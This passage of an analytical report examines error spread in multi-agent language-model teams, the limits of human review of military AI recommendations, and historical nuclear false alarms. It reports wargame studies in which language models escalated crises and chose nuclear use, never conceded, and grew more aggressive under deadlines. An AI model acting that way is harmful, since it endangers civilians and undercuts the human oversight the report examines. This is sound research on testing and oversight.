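- *Propagation.* One agent's error becomes the next agent's input, as with the fuel truck.
- *Configuration.* The way the agents are connected affects the result as strongly as the agents themselves. A check that catches an error before a plan goes out may miss it if the agents work in a different order.

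Richard and colleagues add that whether an error grows or fades depends more on the connections than on the error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested this by planting a single false claim in teams of language-model agents and recording which agents later relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the claim only to reject it.

They modeled the spread like an infection. If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim, its value after the next round of messages is:

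*s*ᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) × *s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

Here β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The researchers fitted β and δ to the spread they had observed.

| Arrangement | Passed on per round (β) | Dropped per round (δ) | Agents holding the claim at the end |
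|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Layers | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layers with links between neighbors | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| No center | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

Most worryingly, agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it, so even the arrangement with the lowest passing rate ended with almost every agent holding it. If each agent in that arrangement reads three others, the number holding the claim roughly doubles each round at first. Once all three of an agent's sources hold it, the agent has a 75 percent chance of adopting it in the next round.

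A team's final answer can still be right when a high share of its agents hold a false claim, since some claims may not affect the answer. The agents also did civilian tasks and presumably had little to check the planted claim against. A headquarters with live sensors could do better if its agents check claims against the sensor data.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) investigated whether testers can predict how an error will spread from measurements of individual agents. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. In some runs, only one agent received the error, while in others every agent that read the shared input received it, like brigades reading a faulty map.

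The researchers then combined the measurements from individual agents to predict how strongly the whole team would react. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Testers might therefore be able to find the weak points in a team before an operation. But the researchers fitted their model to each arrangement separately, so a headquarters that connects an ally's agent would probably have to repeat the measurements.

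They also used the model to choose which agent should receive documents retrieved for the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without retrieval, while the agents processed only 16 percent more text. Giving the documents to any agent would probably have produced some of that gain, but having one agent with outside evidence still seems to help a team considerably.

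### When hierarchy stops errors

Every agent in Xie and colleagues' centralized teams ended up with the false claim. This seems worrying for armed forces, which are hierarchies. Other experiments are more favorable to centralized teams. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error amplification factors, relative to a single agent, of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for centralized teams.

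The figure of 17.2 should be read with care because *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of amplification. One compares a team's error rate with a single agent's, and the other estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. A team can't fail on more than 100 percent of its tasks, so its error rate can be 17.2 times a single agent's only if that agent fails on fewer than 6 percent. The comparison between the two kinds of team is more useful and favors the centralized one by a factor of about four.

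These results probably differ from Xie and colleagues' because of whether the center checks what it receives or just passes it on. Suppose ten staff sections each contribute one part of a plan, each part has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious error, and one error ruins the plan. About 18 percent of plans fail if nobody checks them, compared with about 5 percent if a chief of staff catches three-quarters of the errors.

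But the chief of staff can also be wrong, and then all ten sections work from the same mistake. In this example, the hierarchy is worth having as long as the chief's errors ruin fewer than about 14 percent of plans. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a central agent's failures affect every agent below it, and that those agents generally can't see the whole task. A section that knows only its own part of the plan can't tell that the plan as a whole makes no sense.

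A command hierarchy is best at stopping errors that start at the bottom, if the people above have other evidence and enough time to use it. To stop errors that start at the top, subordinates need to know the purpose of their orders and be able to object. A company commander who can see that a supposed missile unit is a row of fuel trucks is in the best position to catch the mistake, but only if they can report it up the chain as easily as they received the plan.

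Software could help by keeping the original percentage and a link to the original image in each report, so that an officer can see that three reports come from one sighting. When an analyst deletes a symbol, the system could warn everyone whose plan relied on it. Richard and colleagues also discuss separate checking agents at each handoff, but caution that these would catch badly formed messages more easily than well-formed messages that are wrong, such as "Missile unit moving north."

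They also suggest planting known faults where agents hand over work and tracing what happens to them. A headquarters could do the same in an exercise with its whole staff. The organizers might add 50 false entries to the shared map and a few mistakes to the commander's guidance, then record how far each one spreads, who stops it and how long a correction takes to reach the last copy. If the theater revises its plan every three hours and corrections take six, a typical error will survive into two more versions of the plan.

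## Can human approval catch the errors?

Human approval catches some errors, but reviewers in experiments miss many, especially subtle or rare ones. Armed forces usually respond to concerns about bad recommendations by saying that a person makes the final decision. CENTCOM's commander said so about Iran, and the Department of War said so about Agent Network. Drinkall lists human oversight as a built-in feature of Thunderforge, an American tool that drafts and wargames theater-level plans.

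To catch an error, a reviewer has to know the system well enough to recognize situations it can't handle. They also need information that doesn't come from the system, time to use it, and the authority to refuse. Richard and colleagues argue that having an operator present doesn't guarantee effective supervision. They leave how to test supervision to later research, so most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments.

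### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger, as were nearly all the cadets.

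In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The adjusted estimates allow for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

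Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters told them that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment it was wrong as often as the one still being tested. An officer may hear that a program did very well in tests without learning that they all took place in a simulator.

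The experiment may also understate automation bias in a headquarters, because participants had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who opens Maven sees the yellow box first. It also couldn't show whether people notice a threat when the software raises no alert.

The civilians came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. They changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But this is only a correlation, and switching isn't always a mistake, since much of the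 advice was right. The effect of difficulty is clearer because the experimenters controlled it. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points.

### Trusting the software too little

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Teaching officers to distrust software is therefore not necessarily safe.

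Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent, which would make this algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high, because they count everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. Many cadets presumably kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI agreed (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The experiment is therefore much better evidence about following bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

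### When the automation fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend an analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions. In targeting, this is roughly the step from marking a launcher on a map to choosing the aircraft that will bomb it.

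In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the trade-off. They then tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). More automation did not make the operators worse at handling faults, and one measure of their awareness improved.

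Wickens and colleagues reply that the faults were in the plant, while the software that helped the operators never failed. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real work settings. This matters for armed forces because headquarters staff are probably more like control-room operators than like students. An exercise could test the staff properly by having the planning software fail without warning.

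Leaving part of a task to people can help them stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than under full automation. This supports human control of the final step, but faster responses don't show that pilots would notice when the computer has picked the wrong target.

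### How long does a reviewer have?

Twenty reviewers on ten-hour shifts have 12,000 minutes between them each day.

| Items per day | One reviewer per item | Two reviewers per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes each |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds each |

Even these times are generous, because they don't allow for breaks or for work arriving unevenly. If half of the 10,000 items arrive within two hours while all 20 reviewers are on duty, each item gets 29 seconds. Richard and colleagues point out that the pace depends on the software's output, not on how much the staff can handle, so reviewers have the least time when the fighting is heaviest. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles and machines, the time available was often a better predictor than experience of how well they took over.

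A reviewer with 12 minutes can check the recommendation against independent information by opening the original images, comparing them with older ones and looking the building up in another source. There is only time to read the recommendation and look at the picture that came with it if the review lasts 72 seconds.

The headquarters would need 200 reviewers to keep spending 12 minutes on each item at 10,000 items a day. It could instead focus on the riskiest items, but spending 10 minutes on each of 1,000 would leave 13 seconds for each of the other 9,000.

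A system's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 10,000 items a day, the first system would need 960 more reviews daily.

### Obvious faults and subtle ones

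A reviewer can often see an obvious fault in the recommendation itself, such as a tank in the middle of a lake. A subtle fault leaves everything on the screen looking normal, and expertise mostly helps the reviewer know which question to ask. The reviewer has to know how an infrared sensor works and think of checking the weather to notice that the software chose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. They have to suspect that a building has changed and look for a newer source to notice that its target record is outdated.

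Software engineering has the same problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code had a blatant defect, and some had a silent one, which passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

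Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews baggage-screening research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when only 2 percent of images contain one than when half do. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there. As software improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of them.

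More accurate software can still be worth having even if it makes reviewers less alert. If 10 percent of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 200 get through. If only 1 percent are wrong and reviewers catch half, 50 get through.

### What an approval rate hides

An approval rate depends on three unknowns: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject (*d*), and the share of correct ones they reject (*f*).

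Approval rate = 1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Very different headquarters can therefore have the same approval rate. Each of these three refuses 20 of 1,000 recommendations and approves 98 percent:

| Headquarters | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Correct ones refused | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
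| Mediocre software, random refusals | 50 | 1 | 19 | 49 |

Approving everything can even be rational. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the software is more accurate than the person, always following it improves the results. But a person who always follows the software is no longer a safeguard against its errors.

The organizers can distinguish these headquarters by planting errors. If they secretly add 100 wrong recommendations, the careful reviewers should refuse about 90, the inattentive ones about 20 and the random ones about two. Investigators then examine the refusals of real recommendations to see which were justified. If reviewers refused *k* real recommendations that were wrong, and caught a share *d* of the planted ones, about *k*/*d* − *k* real errors got through. For the inattentive reviewers, this gives 20/0.2 − 20 = 80, which matches the table.

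The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the planted ones are so crude that the inattentive reviewers catch 80 percent of them, the formula gives five missed errors instead of 80. Airports have a similar difficulty when they test screeners by inserting recorded images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, as many countries require. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some of these images look unrealistic. In a headquarters, a separate program would also have to withdraw every planted target before it could reach a weapon.

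Planting errors can improve reviewers' ability to catch real ones, as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when all the planted targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. So a headquarters that plants only wrong coordinates shouldn't expect its staff to get better at spotting outdated images.

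*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) stresses that testers also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers refuse. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers would refuse about nine wrong ones and 98 correct ones. After a few weeks in which about 11 of every 12 refusals were mistaken, they might well stop refusing.

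The experts in *EduPanel* also often noticed errors without acting on them. They revised 21 percent of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. An officer in a headquarters can even more easily keep quiet about doubts if a refusal delays a strike and needs a written explanation, while an approval takes one click. The record should include the reasons for refusals, but commanders should not hold a refusal against the officer.

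### Are people better without the software?

People also make mistakes, and software may reduce them. In the DASH-3 trial, fewer than half of the plans people wrote were usable. A human-machine team that misses some errors can still be much better than the staff it replaces, so a force should compare the two.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments from several fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In nearly all these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as happens in military targeting.

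How well people and AI did together depended a great deal on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people recognized birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

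If targeting software becomes more accurate than its reviewers, their involvement may lower average accuracy. This isn't a conclusive argument for removing them, because average accuracy counts all errors equally. An officer who rejects ten real launchers and prevents a strike on one school has made the team less accurate, but many commanders would accept that trade.

The comparison also has to include the number of strikes, because software can lower the error rate without reducing the number of mistakes. If staff alone choose the wrong target 5 percent of the time and strike 200 targets, they hit 10 wrong ones. A team with software that is wrong 1 percent of the time also hits 10 wrong ones if it strikes 1,000.

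### Which remedies work?

The evidence for *training* is promising but weak. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration calling for training against automation bias. The cadets made fewer errors than the civilians, but they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so their training may not be the reason. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, people with a little background in AI followed its advice most often, which is a reason to be cautious about short courses. A course that includes practice on real failures of the system seems more likely to help than a general introduction to AI.

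*Displays of uncertainty* have not helped much so far. Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reanalyzed the same studies and found that only 10 of 74 told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received both explanations and this feedback, the human–AI team tended to outperform its better member, by about 0.30 standard deviations. When they received explanations without feedback, the team did worse than its better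 member, by 0.31. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result, and the positive estimate is quite uncertain.

If Berger and colleagues are right, confidence displays should help most with decisions whose results staff soon see, such as forecasts of fuel use, and least with targeting, where a reviewer may never learn that the supposed launcher destroyed in a strike was a truck. Audits of randomly chosen strikes could supply some of the missing feedback.

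Forced independent checks require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's. The idea has good support in principle. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* found that adding a machine's judgment to one person's can improve accuracy more than adding a second person's, even if the machine is less accurate than the person. But the finding came from combining separate judgments statistically, so it doesn't show that reviewers will combine them well.

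Making reviewers wait is not enough, because they gain very little from spending an extra minute looking at the same picture. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a delay before answering did not stop people from missing rare targets. They also cite conflicting results on whether a second searcher helps.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which is about AI judgments in science, proposes a fuller procedure. Reviewers work out the answer independently, recalculate quantities from the original inputs, and record how long they took and what information they had. No headquarters could do this for 10,000 items a day. If each check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers who spend a tenth of their time on checks can do 40 a day. They could check 20 items chosen at random, to measure how often the software is wrong, and use the other 20 checks on targets near homes, schools and hospitals.

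## Could such an error start or widen a war?

No known war has started because two countries' automated systems reacted to each other, so the final steps from error to war are conjecture. But in well-documented incidents, false warnings have repeatedly sent military crews to their aircraft, and people called off each alert before anyone fired a weapon.

### From a false warning to a war

Suppose two rival countries use software to watch each other's forces and recommend responses. Country A's software misclassifies an exercise in country B as preparations to attack, so A moves its missile launchers out of their garrisons. B's software has learned to associate launchers leaving their garrisons with an imminent attack, so it recommends dispersing B's bombers. A's software then raises its estimate of the chance that B will attack.

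| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| A warning system gives a false alarm, or one side misreads the other's move | Yes, many times |
| Forces respond within minutes, before anyone knows the cause | Yes, with fighters in 1979 and bomber crews in 1980 |
| The opponent's system treats the response as an attack | Not in any of the cases below |
| Leaders run out of time to stop the exchange | No, though officials have believed they had only minutes left |

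Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If A's responses are *a* times as large as B's moves, and B's responses are *b* times as large as A's, each round multiplies the size of the moves by *ab*. After five rounds, the moves shrink to about a tenth of their original size if *a* and *b* are both 0.8, and grow about sixfold if both are 1.2.

Faster software need not change *a* or *b*, but it gives leaders less time to step in. If each round takes two minutes instead of a day, five rounds give them ten minutes instead of five days. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* for real countries. Leaders can also choose at any point to respond less strongly, which is probably the best reason to expect most exchanges to fade.

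An error can also widen a war by hitting a third country. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a different building and that the databases for checking targets had the wrong location for the embassy. China protested furiously but stayed out of the war. Both governments had weeks to deal with the crisis, without software recommending an immediate response.

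### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario entered the live warning system and appeared as a mass Soviet attack on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that warns of missile attacks. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

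According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was running a simulation to test its computers when the data inexplicably moved to the regular display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. The cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

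Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memo, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and radars, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that it contradicted NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. An emergency conference dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes, perhaps because it uses a different start or end point.

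Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But in a secret memo from the same month as the incident, Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, his memo is probably better evidence than a popular account written 36 years later.

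Brown also wrote that new rules had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. The rules barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the warning system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, a computer at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. On March 6, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognized both errors at once. All users had known about the March 6 test for 72 hours, so the warnings to staff had worked even though test data had not been kept separate from real data.

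The lasting remedy was a test facility in a separate building. NORAD spent $16 million on the facility, which had its own copy of the warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Officers caught the error because the simulation had reached NORAD's display but not the direct feeds from the sensors. If a more realistic simulator had also supplied matching satellite and radar data, every screen would have shown the same false information, and the error would have been harder to catch. The Pentagon now wants to connect simulation more closely to operations through Ender's Foundry, so it needs reliable labels on simulated data at least as much as NORAD did.

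### 1980: a chip that typed the number 2

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of June 3 from declassified documents, which disagree on some details:

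| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
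| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains how staff recognized the error. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not match any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. All the posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Even so, the alert took 33 minutes to end, and an aircraft took off after NORAD had called the warning false.

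Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the others, so its staff could not see the missiles that everyone was calling about. NORAD later added a display and changed the format of the test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

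Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because starting engines is reversible and senior leaders would have had to approve many more steps. In 1985 GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports both judgments, since nobody was about to launch a missile but crews twice reacted to a random number.

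The best-known story from these years may be about this alarm. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly learned by phone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the president when a third call canceled the warning. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, dated the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour and the number, with its two 2s, fit June better.

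### 1983: when the satellite was wrong

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told the next command post that the alarm was false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Petrov expected a real attack to be massive and noted that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later found that the satellite Cosmos 1382 had registered sunlight on cloud tops as missile launches. Programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

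Computer errors caused the American false alarms of 1979 and June 1980, while the sensors worked correctly. In this case the sensor itself failed, so more satellite data of the same kind could have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

Petrov made a brave and correct judgment, but he probably did not single-handedly prevent a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood above the satellite center, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, which protected against false alarms. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) argues that a launch-on-warning policy, by contrast, requires assessment and decision to be "almost automatic", with little or no time to correct an error.

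### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is weak evidence of an attack if false alarms are much more common than attacks. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about 10 attacks, which cause 9.9 alarms, and about 100 false alarms:

9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9 percent

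An alarm from this very good system would therefore be false ten times out of eleven. The real system had many more alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, four of which became threat assessment conferences. If the daily chance of an attack was also 1 in 100,000, about one threat assessment conference in 740 would have signalled a real attack.

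Changes to the example show which improvements matter:

| Change | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 9 percent |
| The system detects 99.9 percent of attacks | 9 percent |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 50 percent |
| An independent system, equally good, also raises an alarm | 99.9 percent |
| The other system always repeats the first one's errors | 9 percent |
| An attack becomes 100 times likelier, as in a severe crisis | 91 percent |

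Adding an independent second source helps far more than improving the attack detector, which makes little difference. The last row shows the most dangerous case, because leaders have to estimate for themselves how likely an attack was before the warning. If they wrongly believe that chance has risen to 1 in 1,000, a warning will make them 91 percent sure of an attack when the true figure is 9 percent. Soviet leaders could have made this mistake in 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that many of them feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn.

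A 9 percent chance of nuclear attack is still far too high to ignore. It justifies waking people up and perhaps sending crews to their aircraft, but not launching anything. Automation is therefore much safer for steps that people can reverse, provided the opponent also sees them as reversible.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have studied how language models handle such crises by having them play national leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight fictional nations and found that the models tended to escalate and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Those models are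 now mainly of historical interest.

Payne ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which have since been replaced by newer models. In each game, two fictional nuclear superpowers, each led by a model, faced one of seven crises, such as a contest over resources or fear of a first strike. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting games against itself twice.

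| Model | Tactical nuclear use or worse | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in either of its two cases. Payne's game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Only the player whose action was replaced knew about the accident, so the opponent would have seen the all-out attack but not the limited one GPT-5.2 had chosen.

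Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The result is still worrying for a force that wants an AI adviser for moments when time is short, because testing it only in scenarios without deadlines could miss the problem completely.

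The models made about 650 decisions and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

These rates do not predict what a military system would do. The games are also simulations, with the same weakness as the planning trials in Las Vegas. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, so the rules may have made escalation look more attractive than it is. No people played Payne's game, so it is unknown whether they would have been more restrained. A military system would also have different instructions, training and data, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how such systems would behave from the behavior of public models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms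 control, but still relies on invented scenarios.

The games are better for finding faults than for estimating risk. If a model's advice changes completely when somebody adds a deadline, its developers have something specific to investigate.

### Is a "flash war" like a flash crash?

People who worry about automated escalation often compare it with automated trading. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A joint report that year by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described how a program sold a huge number of futures contracts in an already volatile market. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which helped push prices down further.

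The crash shows that programs can together cause a disaster even when each one follows its own rules. It happened too fast for anyone to discuss it. War differs from the crash in several ways, and most of the differences make war look worse.

An algorithmic error is harder to contain in war than in a financial market. During the 2010 flash crash, an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. No outside authority can pause two armies like this, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Markets also tend to correct themselves because very low prices attract buyers, but a country that has just lost an air base has no similar reason to de-escalate.

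A trading program can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but a brigade needs hours to move and a bomber hours to reach its target. These delays give people time to stop most conventional military exchanges, but they offer the least protection in missile defense, cyberattacks and nuclear warning. In October 1979 a radar warning of a missile launch off Oregon turned out to be caused by an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Colonel William Odom, an aide to Brzezinski, wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

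Governments can still borrow the idea of a pause. They could limit how far a system may raise the alert level before a person approves the next step, and they could call the other side before moving forces in ways it might misread.

### Could better software prevent a war?

Technology has already given leaders more time. Radars in the early 1960s could warn of a missile attack about 15 minutes ahead, according to the National Security Archive. Later satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes, except for missiles from nearby submarines. Officers could also check the computers against better sensors, which helped to end the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

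AI could extend both advantages. If leaders have 25 minutes, and staff need 10 to assess the warning and 8 to prepare options, 7 minutes remain for the decision. Software that cut the staff's work to 5 minutes would leave 20. It could also compare satellite, radar and other data in seconds and flag 200 missiles that appear on only one display.

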